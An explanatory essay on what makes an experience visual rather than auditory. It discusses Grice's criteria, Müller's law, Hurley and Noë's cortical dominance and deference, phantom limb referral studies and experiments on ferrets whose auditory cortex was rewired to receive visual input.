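# Sensory substitution, neural plasticity and whether relational structure fixes sensory modality

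## What does it mean to say that an experience is visual rather than auditory?

A sensory modality is a kind of sense, such as sight, hearing, touch, smell or taste. Most counts include a few more, such as the sense of balance. People rarely wonder which modality their own experiences belong to, but it is harder to explain what makes an experience visual rather than auditory. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed that it depends on the part of the brain that is active, the source of the input, the way sensation changes when the perceiver moves, or the pattern of similarities among experiences.

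In ordinary seeing, all of these factors occur together. Light enters the eyes, the eyes feed the visual cortex at the back of the brain, the scene shifts as the head turns, and the experiences resemble one another in the ways that colours and shapes do. Ordinary cases therefore can't show which factor makes an experience visual, but two lines of research study cases in which the factors separate. One is research on neural plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise itself after injury, blindness or surgery, which examines what happens when a brain area gets its input from an unusual source. The other uses sensory substitution devices, which turn the signals of one sense into stimuli for another, for instance by converting a camera image into a pattern of vibration on the skin.

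### Modality, quality and two questions

Red and green are different qualities within one modality, sight. A quality is a way an experience can feel within a modality, as a high pitch is within hearing. In 1878 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz distinguished differences of quality from differences of modality by asking whether one can pass from one sensation to another by small steps. One can pass from red through orange to yellow, or glide from a low note to a high one, but no series of intermediate sensations leads from red to a high note. The test works well as a first approximation. It may be less clear-cut than Helmholtz supposed, since people readily match bright lights to high pitches, which suggests that some kind of comparison between modalities is possible even without intermediate sensations to connect them.

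The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, whose 2003 work set the terms for much of the later debate, distinguished two questions, roughly as follows. The comparative question is why activity in one part of the brain goes with seeing and activity in another part with hearing, given that both go with some experience. The absolute question is why any physical activity goes with experience at all.

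In his 1872 lecture *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond was thoroughly pessimistic about the absolute question. He imagined a scientist with "astronomical" knowledge of the brain, who could calculate the position and motion of its every particle as astronomers calculate the paths of planets. The same knowledge of a muscle or a gland would leave nothing to explain except what matter and force themselves are. In the brain, he argued, it "discloses to us nothing but matter in motion", and why any such motion should go with a pain or the smell of a rose would remain unexplained. Yet in the same lecture he was quite sure what makes seeing different from hearing. So a person can hold a definite view on the comparative question while despairing of the absolute one. Most of the evidence from rewired brains and substitution devices bears only on the comparative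 question.

### Grice's four criteria

Among philosophers the usual starting point is H. P. Grice's essay of 1962, "Some Remarks about the Senses", which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. Grice imagined a report that some creature has a sense unknown to us. A sceptic might reply that the creature is only using a familiar sense through an unfamiliar organ. To settle the dispute one needs a way of telling senses apart, and Grice listed four candidates:

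- the properties perceived: sight gives colour, shape and size, while hearing gives loudness, pitch and tone;
- the character of the experience: what seeing itself is like, setting aside what one learns by it;
- the physical stimulus: light for sight, sound waves for hearing, contact for touch;
- the organ and mechanism: how the sense organ works and how it connects with the brain.

Grice allowed that there might be no single essential criterion for distinguishing the senses. Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, finds it unclear whether Grice meant to describe how people distinguish them or to recommend a way to do so.

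Echolocation shows how the criteria can disagree. Some blind people click their tongues and judge from the echoes where an object is, how large it is and roughly what shape it has. The stimulus is sound and the organ is the ear, so by those two criteria they are hearing. But the properties they perceive (the distance, size and outline of silent objects) are closer to those associated with sight. By the character of the experience, the ability is something like touch, since many blind people used to describe it as a pressure on the face. It was once called "facial vision", although experiments in the 1940s found that people lost the ability when their ears were plugged.

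Ordinary senses are also hard to tell apart. In *Perception, Exploration, and the Primacy of Touch*, Matthew Ratcliffe points out that touch has no clearly bounded organ and depends on pressure, vibration and heat, while hearing also depends on pressure changes, in the inner ear. People can also feel things that are not touching their skin, as when a bus passenger feels bumps in the road through the seat. O'Callaghan (2021) holds that philosophers still lack a satisfactory account of what separates one sense from another, despite having plenty of candidates.

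Grice spends much of his essay asking whether the three more public criteria could distinguish the senses without the character of the experience. His test case is a man with a coin on each palm who says that one looks larger than the other though they feel the same size. If we restate this using only the properties perceived, the coins seem to have colours, a certain warmth and roughness, unequal sizes, and equal sizes. We can't tell from this list whether the inequality is seen or felt. Appealing to what looking is like would settle the question at once, but this is difficult because seeing appears to be, in Grice's word, "diaphanous". Someone who tries to attend to the seeing itself finds only the thing seen.

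The coin example is no longer a problem if we distinguish the senses by stimulus and organ as well as by the properties detected. The man detects a difference in size with his eyes, through light, and sameness of size with his hands, through pressure. Grice then supplied a case in which this repair seems to fail. Friendly Martians arrive with two pairs of eyes, one above the other. Both pairs respond to light and let the Martians detect colour, size and shape, but their language has one verb for what they do with the upper pair and another for what they do with the lower. Judged by properties, stimulus and organ, both activities are seeing. Yet we would still want to ask the Martians whether blue through the upper eyes is like blue through the lower ones. If they answered that there was all the difference in the world, Grice thought, we would be inclined to say that at least one of the two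 activities was not seeing.

A critic will want to know how such a difference could show itself. Grice's reply was that a Martian who acquired the lower eyes late in life, with the upper pair not working, might at first be unable to apply the colour words correctly. This suggests a difference in character but hardly proves one, since a new organ might need a period of adjustment even if the experiences it finally gave were the same as the old ones. The case does show that talk of "the senses" mixes two questions. One is how to sort faculties, and for that the organ or the stimulus may be as good a basis as any. The other is what an experience is like. In the sense that matters for substitution devices, a visual-like experience resembles human seeing in what it is like, whatever organ supplies the input, and an auditory-like one resembles human hearing in the same way. On this second question,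 one of Grice's four criteria, the character of the experience, is the thing to explain, and the other three, the properties, the stimulus and the mechanism, are candidates for what it depends on rather than rivals to it.

### Müller's law and the crossed nerves

Physiologists reached the same issue in a different way. If you press on the side of a closed eye, you see a patch of light, though no light has entered. The German physiologist Johannes Müller (1801–1858) based his law of specific nerve energies on facts like this. The law holds that each sensory nerve yields its own kind of sensation however one excites it, so a blow to the eye makes you see light and an electric current in the inner ear makes you hear sound. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Johannes Peter Müller*, he first stated the law in a book on vision in 1826. *Realism without Tears I*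 (Isaac, 2018) gives the mature version, from Müller's physiology handbook, as the claim that we directly sense the activity of our sensory nerves and not the qualities of outside things.

According to the encyclopaedia article *Law of specific nerve energies*, Müller traced the kind of experience to a special quality of the energy in each nerve. A generation later, du Bois-Reymond instead thought that every nerve fibre carries the same process, varying only in strength. He could point to an experiment in which the French physiologist Vulpian cut a taste nerve and a motor nerve of the tongue, let them heal together crosswise, and found that excitation passed from one into the other. If the nerves are all alike, whatever makes one sensation a sight and another a sound must lie further in, and du Bois-Reymond placed it in the brain regions that Müller had called "sense-substances".

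To illustrate the point, du Bois-Reymond imagined a surgeon who cuts the optic and auditory nerves and joins each to the stump of the other. He told his audience that the patient would then hear lightning as a bang and see thunder as a series of flashes. In a note to *Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens. Die sieben Welträthsel*, the German printing of 1898, he credited the idea to Donders and added that the doctrine still had difficulties with some of the senses, especially touch.

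The operation separates two things that Grice's fourth criterion groups together, the sense organ and its connection with the brain. In the crossed patient, the organ is an eye but the connection is that of an ear. Du Bois-Reymond was certain that the brain end determines the kind of experience, but he acknowledged that the experiment was impossible, so this was only a prediction. It assumes not just that nerve signals are all the same, but also that the receiving brain region keeps its character whatever input it gets. Hurley and Noë call that outcome cortical dominance, and they call the opposite outcome, in which the new input determines the kind of experience, cortical deference. Signals of one physical type can still arrive in very different patterns, and a region that received the patterns of hearing for months might change what it does. Even if the prediction is right, it only identifies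 where the difference between sight and sound arises, and leaves open why activity in that region goes with sights rather than sounds.

### Quality space, relational structure and isomorphism

Some philosophers look for the answer in the way experiences are related to one another, and this approach needs three definitions.

A quality space is an ordering of qualities in which distance stands for dissimilarity. One can build such a space for colours by showing people many pairs of colours, asking how different the two colours in each pair look, and placing the colours so that the distances fit the answers. In an invented example, a viewer does this for red, orange and green, and a listener does the same for three sounds, A, B and C.

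| Colours | Sounds | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | A and B | 2 |
| orange and green | B and C | 5 |
| red and green | A and C | 6 |

If we remove the names, what remains is the relational structure, which is three items with distances of 2, 5 and 6 between them. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two sets that preserves the specified relations in both directions. Matching red with A, orange with B and green with C is an isomorphism because the distance between any two colours equals the distance between the corresponding sounds. In symbols, d(x, y) = d′(f(x), f(y)) for every pair of colours x and y, where f is the matching, d the distance between colours and d′ the distance between sounds. Swapping A and B in this matching would not preserve the distances, because red and green are 6 apart but the corresponding sounds, B and C, are only 5 apart.

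Under this definition, whether an isomorphism exists depends on which relations we specify. If we had required only the order of the three dissimilarities to match, and not their size, distances of 1, 2 and 3 would also have matched. The less we specify, the easier it is to find a match. A structure can also have members that its relations don't distinguish. If the distance between red and green were 5 instead of 6, red and orange would stand in exactly the same relations to everything else. Swapping them would leave the structure unchanged, so we couldn't tell from a description of the structure which was which.

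In the table, three colours share a structure with three sounds, even though we see the colours and hear the sounds. This is not very surprising with only three items. It is much harder to say whether the structure of one complete sense could match that of another.

### Four things that "structure" may mean

The claim that structure fixes modality may be about any of four things, and it could be true of one but false of another.

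Relational structure may mean the similarities between experiences within one sense. The space of colours places red nearer to orange than to green, but it contains no sounds, so it doesn't capture the difference between seeing and hearing. It could single out sight only by its overall shape, meaning its number of dimensions and pattern of distances, and only if no other sense had the same shape.

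The relevant relations may instead be those across all of a subject's experiences. These include the lack of any gradual path from red to a high note, which Helmholtz pointed out, and the close agreement of sight and touch about shape. Grice thought this agreement too tight to break down for one object alone. If something looks square and feels round, one can try to fit it into a round hole that should admit it only if touch is right, and the result will normally settle the shape. Including relations across the senses helps the structuralist, who holds that relations to other experiences fix what an experience is like. Even if the relations within one sense matched those within another, that sense might still have a unique place in the whole network.

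Sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes as the perceiver or the object moves, are another kind of structure. When you walk towards a tree, its image grows, and when you shut your eyes, the image disappears. Shutting your eyes doesn't change the sound of a bell, but turning your head changes the balance between your ears. O'Regan and Noë, in a passage that Ratcliffe quotes, distinguish vision from hearing by "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions". These rules relate sensation to movement, so someone could know every similarity between colours without knowing the rules.

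Last, there is the causal organisation of the brain or machine, meaning which internal states cause which others and how these states connect to inputs and outputs. Two systems could give identical similarity judgements but differ in causal organisation, for example if one computes its answers and the other looks them up in a stored list.

The verdicts can diverge widely, as the case of the crossed patient shows. Suppose du Bois-Reymond was right and the patient sees thunder. These experiences then resemble and differ from one another as visual experiences do, for example in brightness. Their sensorimotor contingencies, however, are those of hearing, because the flashes persist when the patient's eyes close and vary as sounds do when the head turns. The patient's experience as a whole has lost the earlier agreement between what the eyes show and what the hands feel, because signals from the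 eyes now produce experiences of sound. The causal organisation is unchanged if it includes only the wiring inside the cortex, but changed if it also includes the route from the ear.

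## What is the difference between cortical dominance and cortical deference?

Du Bois-Reymond assumed that a brain region produces the same kind of experience whatever input it receives, so he didn't consider that his patient with crossed nerves might go on seeing lightning and hearing thunder. Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), treated this as an open empirical question. Injury, blindness and experimental surgery can all bring input to parts of the cortex that don't normally receive it. Hurley and Noë argued that the cortex dominates in some of these cases and defers in others, and that this difference needs explaining.

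### Sources, areas and feelings

Their schema starts with two sources of input, A and B, each a kind of stimulation at the sense organs or the skin. A normally goes to cortical area 1 and B to area 2. We identify these areas by their location in the brain, not their function. Activity in area 1 normally comes with one kind of experience, the A-feeling, and activity in area 2 with another, the B-feeling.

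Then area 2 receives input from A instead of B, perhaps because a surgeon has cut the pathway from B, or because the person has lost the limb or organ or never had it. The cortex dominates if the person has the B-feeling when A activates area 2, and defers if the person has the A-feeling.

Dominance and deference differ in whether the feeling that goes with a cortical area's activity changes when the area receives input from a new source. Normally source A activates area 1, whose activity goes with the A-feeling, and source B activates area 2, whose activity goes with the B-feeling. In the simplest case, rerouting makes source A activate area 2 instead. In dominance, area 2's activity still goes with the B-feeling, so the person gets a B-feeling from source A. In deference, area 2's activity comes to go with the A-feeling, so the experience still matches its source. In notes for a talk on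 the paper, Hurley and Noë call dominance illusory and deference veridical, meaning true to the source.

A and B can be broad or narrow. The rerouting is between senses if A is touch to the skin and B is light to the eye, and within one sense if A is touch to the face and B is touch to the arm. Only rerouting between senses bears directly on what makes an experience visual rather than auditory. Rerouting within touch can at most show what makes a touch feel like it is on the arm rather than the face, and that explanation might not apply to differences between senses.

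The schema offers two outcomes, but others are possible. Activity in area 2 might make no difference to what the person feels, or it might produce a feeling unlike either of the old ones. So before calling a case dominance or deference, we need to know that A reaches area 2 and that the activity it causes there contributes to experience. Both conditions matter for the best-known example of dominance.

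### Touch on the face, felt in a missing hand

After losing an arm, most people still feel sensations such as itching or tingling where the limb used to be. Some also report that a touch on the face, for instance while shaving, produces a feeling in the missing hand. Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023) recount in *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation* that this referral of touch was very specific in a few famous patients. Hot water on the face felt warm on the phantom hand, and touching neighbouring spots on the face produced feelings in neighbouring fingers.

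The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and his colleagues explained this by the layout of the primary somatosensory cortex, the strip of the brain that receives touch signals. It contains a map of the body in which the hand area lies between the areas for the face and the upper arm. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that, long after an arm has lost its sensory nerves, its part of the map can respond to touches on the chin. As *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (2014) recounts, Ramachandran's group argued that the same change happens in human amputees and that they feel referred touch as a direct result.

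In Hurley and Noë's terms, A is touch to the face, B is touch to the arm, and areas 1 and 2 are the neighbouring parts of the map. The amputation deprives area 2 of B, and A spreads into it. A touch on the cheek now activates both areas, and the person feels it both on the cheek and on the missing arm. The feeling on the cheek is expected, since area 1 still has its normal input. The feeling on the arm is the evidence for dominance, because it suggests that area 2 still produces feelings in the arm even though its input now comes from the face.

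Hurley and Noë knew of two complications. Referral can begin less than a day after amputation, which suggests that losing the arm unmasks existing connections rather than causing new ones to grow. The match between places on the face and places on the phantom can also become disorganised and shift over time, so they allowed that even this case might depart from strict dominance.

If face input reaches an amputee's arm area, the person's reports can reveal dominance but not deference. If the arm area deferred, the person would feel a touch only on the face, just as they would if no face input had reached the arm area. So an amputee who reports no referral gives us no evidence of deference.

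### How common is referral, and does the face take over?

Estimates of how often referral occurs depend on how researchers ask. Collins, McKean and colleagues (2017), in *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, brushed the faces of 19 people who were missing all or part of an arm. Eight of them, or 42 per cent, reported a feeling in the phantom. The cheek produced the most reports, but the same part of the face did not always correspond to the same part of the hand. When the brush touched the cheek, two people felt it in the little finger and two in the first finger. Some people felt it in the thumb or palm when it touched the forehead or the chin.

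An amputee in such a test may well guess what the experimenter is looking for, and Amoruso and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They tested 18 people who had lost a hand or arm, 19 people born with one hand, and 22 people with two hands. Small motors vibrated against ten places on the body, and after each vibration participants reported whether they had felt one sensation or more than one, and if more, on which hand. To give everyone similar expectations, the researchers falsely told participants that some vibrations stimulated a newly discovered kind of nerve fibre, which could produce a second sensation elsewhere, most often on the hands. They said a red circle meant that this was likely and a grey circle that it was unlikely, but the colour had nothing to do with the vibration.

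All three groups reported second sensations, the amputees no more often than the others. Reports were somewhat more frequent after the red circle. They came from many parts of the body, not just the face, and amputees didn't report them significantly more often on the phantom hand than on the intact one. People born with one hand reported sensations on a hand they had never had, which led Amoruso and colleagues to suspect that many participants were going along with the suggestion rather than feeling anything new.

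The experiment shows that a suitable setting can produce reports of referral in people who have not lost a limb, but it doesn't show that every such report is an artefact. One amputee reported the classical pattern of referral from the face, and another had referred feelings from his neck in daily life. The most interesting comparison, between the phantom and the intact hand when the face vibrated, included only ten amputees. The difference came close to significance (p = 0.058) in the direction Ramachandran's account predicts. The Bayes factor, a ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured a real difference by about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. However, the amputees did not differ significantly from the other groups on this measure.

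Whether the face takes over the hand area in human amputees is a separate question, and the evidence has moved against the idea. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (2015) gives it some support. It reports that the centre of activity for the lips lay on average 7.8 millimetres nearer the midline of the brain on the side that had served the missing hand than on the other side. The hand area lies in that direction, so the result is consistent with the face map having moved somewhat towards it. A more traditional way of measuring distance on the same scans gave a similar overall effect, but the follow-up comparisons were no longer significant.

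*Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* (2022) found that the lip area had shifted in people born without a hand but found no significant shift in amputees, though some of its statistics were inconclusive. Both studies compared amputees with other people, or one side of the brain with the other. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) was better suited to the question because it compared each person's scans from before and after amputation. It followed only three people, for between six months and five years after the operation, and found no sign of lip activity moving into the hand area. The monkey results may also have encouraged too much confidence, because, according to *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the lip activity that appeared in the animals' hand area was much weaker than the activity in the normal face area.

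Amoruso and colleagues looked for a subtler overlap by scanning people as they moved a thumb or parts of the face. Amputees moved their phantom thumbs. In the hand area, the activity patterns for face and thumb were no more alike in amputees than in two-handed people. Even the participant with classical referral showed no unusual overlap. Referral concerns touch, but the scans recorded activity during movement, so the study could have missed an overlap specific to touch.

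The phantom hand therefore looks like a poor example of dominance, even if some amputees do feel touches to the face in it. Dominance requires that area 2 receive a new source and still produce its old feeling. If the face never takes over the hand area, the rerouting in the schema hasn't occurred, and the feeling must have another cause. Phantom sensations may still suggest that a hand area can produce hand-feelings after losing its old source, but they don't show what would happen if it received a new one.

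### Two explanations that Hurley and Noë reject

Hurley and Noë compared the phantom limb with cases they regarded as deference and with synaesthesia, in which a person may, for example, experience colour on hearing a word.

| Case | Rerouting | When it begins | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputee who feels a touch to the face on a missing arm | within touch | after amputation | dominance |
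| Ferret whose auditory cortex receives input from the eye | between senses | soon after birth | deference |
| Braille reader, blind from an early age, whose visual cortex responds to touch | between senses | birth or early childhood | deference |
| Synaesthete who sees colours on hearing words | between senses | as early as the person can remember | dominance, if unusual connections are the cause |

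In the first three cases, the cortex defers when the rerouting is between senses and dominates when it is within one, but synaesthesia appears to be dominance between senses. A weaker generalization could still hold, that only rerouting between senses can produce deference, though it doesn't always do so. Hurley and Noë thought that even if this were true, it wouldn't explain why crossing from one sense to another allows an area to change its kind of experience.

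Another proposal is that the outcome depends on timing. A young brain would not yet have settled into a fixed set of feelings, so an area that gets new input early could take on the feeling that goes with it, while a mature area would keep its established role. Synaesthesia is again a difficulty, since it seems to be dominance that starts early in life. The proposal would need to be weakened in a similar way, so that an early start makes deference possible but doesn't guarantee it. It would then predict that late rerouting always leads to dominance. Hurley and Noë's evidence from people who lost their sight later in childhood couldn't settle this, because it showed activity in the visual cortex but not what that activity felt like.

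They also pointed to people who were born without an arm but feel a phantom one. If a touch to the face produced feelings in such a phantom, it would be another case of early dominance, but they didn't know whether this ever happens. One of the eight people who reported referral to Collins and colleagues had been missing the limb from birth. This is only one report, and suggestion could account for it, because people born with one hand also reported sensations on the missing hand in Amoruso and colleagues' experiment, at about the same rate as everyone else.

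Brain scans of people born without a hand may be better evidence, because in them the face map does seem to spread into the area that would have served the hand. Yet all 19 one-handed people whom Amoruso and colleagues tested said they had no phantom sensations. If facial activity in that area contributes to their experience, it apparently doesn't make them feel a hand. This would be early deference within a single sense, which the timing proposal predicts and the proposal about crossing between senses does not. But because the area never served a hand in these people, it may never have produced the feeling of a hand in the first place. Or the facial activity there may make no difference to what they feel.

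If we drop the phantom limb from the table because the face may never take over the hand area, the remaining cases are all between senses and all begin early. Neither proposal can explain why Hurley and Noë's verdicts on these cases still differ, since the cases are alike in the respects that the proposals mention. This strengthens the case against both proposals, but it also creates a problem for Hurley and Noë. Synaesthesia is then the only example of dominance in the table, and they admitted that it was unclear whether synaesthesia comes from unusual connections at all. If it doesn't, the table contains no secure case of dominance, and there is much less reason to ask why the cortex sometimes dominates.

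They also complain more generally that both proposals are shallow explanations, even if they turn out to be partly true, and that the one about crossing between senses would do little more than redescribe the data. The charge of shallowness is a little unfair to the timing proposal, which at least makes predictions about people nobody has yet tested. A biologist might also support it with a mechanism, for instance by showing that certain connections stabilise in childhood and resist change afterwards. That would explain why a brain area can take on a new function early in life but not later. The complaint still seems right about the comparative question, because the mechanism wouldn't explain why the new function comes with a feeling of touch rather than of sight.

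### Why deference is compatible with dependence on the brain

Hurley and Noë held that activity in one patch of cortex could go with seeing in some people and with touch in others without anything outside the brain making the difference. They accepted that experience may depend wholly on the brain, meaning that there could be no difference in experience without some difference in the brain. Philosophers call this relation supervenience.

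The temptation comes from confusing a place in the brain with its activity. Dominance is the claim that the place fixes the feeling, while supervenience is only the claim that the activity does, and one place can have many kinds of activity. Similarly, what you hear from a loudspeaker may depend entirely on how its cone moves, but the same loudspeaker can play speech or a violin. Even the vision scientists Davida Teller and Edward Pugh, who in 1983 coined the term "bridge locus" for the neurons they took to be the immediate basis of seeing, tied each perceptual state to a particular pattern of activity in those neurons.

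In their talk notes, Hurley and Noë add that rerouting can change the properties of the cortex down to single cells. An area that defers may therefore have changed internally along with its input, so that both its activity and the experience are new. Refuting supervenience would require a person whose experience changed while their brain activity stayed the same in every respect, and none of the rewiring cases comes close to that.

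Someone who thinks the brain alone explains experience could try to use this concession against them. Once neuroscientists have a full table that pairs each kind of neural activity with a kind of experience, we could look up the answer to any comparative question, and perhaps nothing further would need explaining. Hurley and Noë replied that the table would show which pattern goes with touch and which with sight, but not why. They proposed to look for the explanation in the relations between brain, body and surroundings, though they left open the possibility that experience itself depends only on the brain.

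Other philosophers have drawn a bolder conclusion from the plasticity cases, that the machinery of consciousness extends beyond the head. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* presents this as an argument from variable neural correlates and cites a 2010 piece in which Hurley asks why skin and skull should mark a privileged boundary. But the argument needs the same neural activity to accompany different experiences, and cortical deference shows only that activity in the same area can do so. Where deference occurs, it does show that the location of the activity is not enough to make an experience visual.

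## What does the rewired ferret brain show?

Neuroscientists have carried out roughly half of the operation du Bois-Reymond imagined. They have made nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets grow into the brain's pathway for hearing, so that light activates the auditory cortex. Hurley and Noë treat the result as deference between senses, because the adult animals respond to this light as light, not as sound. The evidence that the cortex changes is good, but inferring what the animals experience from how they respond is much less secure.

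### How light reaches the auditory cortex

Signals from the eye and the ear pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. Each sense has its own part of the thalamus, which sends fibres to that sense's primary area of cortex. To reroute vision, surgeons clear a space in the auditory thalamus and let fibres from the retina grow into it.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes an operation on ferrets one day after birth. The surgeons cut the auditory thalamus off from its normal input and destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that normally receives fibres from the retina. Retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus. *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus* (Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues, 1997) reports that these fibres end in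 scattered clusters.

The fibres from the auditory thalamus to the primary auditory cortex stay as they were, but they now carry activity that began in the eye. So if the cortex develops differently, the likely cause is the pattern of that activity and not a new set of fibres. The operation takes place on the first day after birth, before the rewired area could have specialised in sound. At that age, the fibres from the thalamus are still below their final position in the cortex, and the longer connections between cortical neurons have not begun to grow.

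Even in a normal ferret, however, some neurons in the auditory cortex respond to light. According to *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009), 15 to 20 per cent of neurons in the primary auditory areas respond to visual stimuli, and about half or more do in higher areas. Sharma and colleagues found no visual response in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their imaging method pools the activity of many neurons and might miss a scattered minority. The rewiring may therefore build partly on an existing sensitivity to light.

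### A visual map in the auditory cortex

The cochlea, in the inner ear, sorts sounds by frequency along its length. Normal auditory cortex keeps this order, so its neurons' preferred frequency changes in one direction across the surface and stays roughly constant in the other. The retina is a sheet, so a map of it needs two dimensions. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1990), in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the rewired area contained an orderly map of the retina, and so of visual space, instead of a frequency map. They traced its layout partly to the fibres from the thalamus, which keep the arrangement typical of hearing, and partly to the patterns of activity coming from the retina.

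Two years later the same laboratory recorded from single neurons. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, found cells that responded best to edges at a particular angle, or to movement in a particular direction, and were about as selective as cells in normal visual cortex. But the cells in the rewired area responded to larger regions of the visual field than those cells did, responded more weakly to visual stimuli, and took longer to react when the experimenters stimulated their inputs electrically.

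In normal visual cortex, neurons that respond most strongly to edges at the same angle lie together in small domains. At some points several domains meet, and the preferred angle turns through its whole range around that point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues looked for this arrangement by imaging the cortex of four rewired and three normal ferrets while the animals viewed striped patterns. They also injected a tracer at one spot in the cortex and mapped the patches of neurons that send fibres to it.

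| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for the angle of an edge | sharp | equally sharp | no visual response in the images |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Size of the domains | smaller | larger | none |
| Patches of neurons connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of these connections | side to side | side to side | front to back |
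| Regularity of these connections | highest | intermediate | lowest |

Neurons in the rewired area are as selective for the angle of a line as neurons in visual cortex, but their map of angles is coarser and less regular. The connections within the area also changed and, as in visual cortex, tended to link places that respond most strongly to similar angles. Some of the differences may come from the eye, because most of the fibres that reach the rewired area belong to a different class of retinal cell from those that supply visual cortex. Others may reflect limits on how far activity can reshape this part of the brain.

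The changes extend beyond the primary area. Sharma and colleagues found cells tuned to angles in a neighbouring auditory area. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, report that the connections between the two hemispheres had reorganised. However, Hurley and Noë cite earlier anatomical work in which the rewired area kept its links with other auditory areas and formed no abnormal links with visual cortex, so signals from the eye still enter a network of areas that normally deal with sound.

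### Can the animals use it?

Experiments on hamsters, many of them by the neuroscientist Douglas Frost and his colleagues, show that rewired animals can act on the redirected information, which a map in the cortex doesn't show by itself. The researchers induced the retina to send fibres to the auditory thalamus and found that light could guide behaviour through this route even when the normal route from the eye to primary visual cortex was missing. Izraeli (2002) describes the converse operation, in which removing hamsters' eyes led sound to activate parts of the brain that normally serve sight.

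These results make it unlikely that the rewiring depends on something peculiar to ferrets. But they provide little evidence about modality, because a hamster that uses light to find a reward might do just as well if each light gave it a distinctive experience of sound.

In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested how ferrets classify such input by letting them respond to it as light or as sound. Georgia State University, where Pallas later had her own laboratory, describes the experiment as a test of "labeled lines", the idea that activity in auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound. Each half of the brain mainly processes the opposite half of the visual field. The researchers rewired only one half of the brain, so a light on one side of the animal reached normal visual cortex, while a light on the other side could reach the rewired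 auditory cortex.

The experimenters trained the ferrets using the intact half of the brain. The animals had to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound. The experimenters then tested them with a light in a part of the visual field served only by the new route. This restriction is essential because the operation that Sharma and colleagues describe doesn't itself remove the normal route from the eye to visual cortex. If that route had carried signals from the test light, the ferrets could have chosen the correct side without using the rewired area.

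The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. They could also use the new route to tell wide stripes from narrow ones, although they couldn't resolve stripes as fine as normal vision allows.

The neuroscientist Nicholas Swindale concluded that the experiment had refuted the old prediction about crossed pathways. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) quotes him and agrees. But du Bois-Reymond imagined a patient whose optic and auditory nerves were already in use when a surgeon cut and crossed them, whereas the ferrets were only a day old. Even if a ferret rewired at birth sees lightning, a patient rewired as an adult might still hear it.

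### From choosing the light side to seeing

According to Mind Hacks, a ferret would go to the sound side if light on the rewired side felt most like a sound, and to the light side if it felt most like a light. The ferrets went to the light side, so Mind Hacks concludes that they experienced the light as visual.

Suppose the ferrets chose by how the experience felt. Call the experience from the rewired side x, a normal experience of light v and a normal experience of sound a. If d stands for dissimilarity, as it did for the colours and sounds in the invented table, the choice shows at most that d(x, v) < d(x, a), meaning that x is more like seeing than like hearing. It could still be very unlike both. A person who has learned to press one button for a flash and another for a tone might well press the tone button when they feel a vibration on the skin, but this wouldn't make the vibration a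 sound. The ferrets had no third option, so the test could not have detected an experience of some other kind.

The ferrets could also have chosen by what they had learned rather than by how the experience felt. They grew up with one half of the brain normal and the other rewired. Whenever something moved across the middle of their visual field, the input passed from one half to the other, so the ferrets could learn that both kinds of input came from the same things. So even if a light on one side looked bright and a light on the other sounded like a hum, a ferret with months of practice might treat them alike. People similarly react to the smell of smoke as they would to the sight of it.

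Even without such learning, the two inputs share features that aren't obviously related to what seeing is like. Both indicate a direction, change when the eyes move and stop when the eyes close. A ferret could group the test light with the training light because of any of these features. Visual information can also guide a choice without any experience of seeing. Some people with damage to primary visual cortex, for example, can point to objects they say they don't see, which is called blindsight. So the right choice doesn't guarantee that the ferret experienced anything through the new route.

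If the ferrets had gone to the sound side, the result would have been harder to explain away. They would have done so even though the input came from the eye, had a position in space and had always been used alongside normal vision. A resemblance to hearing would then have been quite a good explanation. The experiment could therefore have revealed cortical dominance, and its failure to do so is some evidence against dominance in ferrets rewired at birth. It is weaker evidence that the animals see with the rewired area, since so many other explanations predict the same choice.

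Researchers could narrow the options by training ferrets on several lights and several sounds, then measuring which ones the animals confuse with a light on the rewired side. If a ferret confused a dim light on the rewired side with a dim light on the normal side, and a bright one with a bright one, but never confused either with a sound, we would have part of a quality space and not just a single comparison. This still wouldn't rule out learned associations, especially if the animals had spent their lives matching the two sides.

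### Could the function change without the experience?

Hurley and Noë credit the philosopher Ned Block with a more general doubt. The rewired area might take over the work of vision while its activity still came with the kind of experience that auditory cortex normally yields. A light on the rewired side would then produce a sound-like experience that had a position, an angle and a direction of movement. The ferret would use this experience for everything it normally uses sight for, including choosing the light side.

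Hurley and Noë accept that the ferret experiments leave room for this. They reply by citing blind Braille readers, who can describe what they feel when researchers disrupt activity in their visual cortex. Even if those descriptions settle the human case, they support the ferret case only by analogy. The species differ, and so does the rerouting, because tactile input reaches visual cortex in the Braille readers, while visual input reaches auditory cortex in the ferrets.

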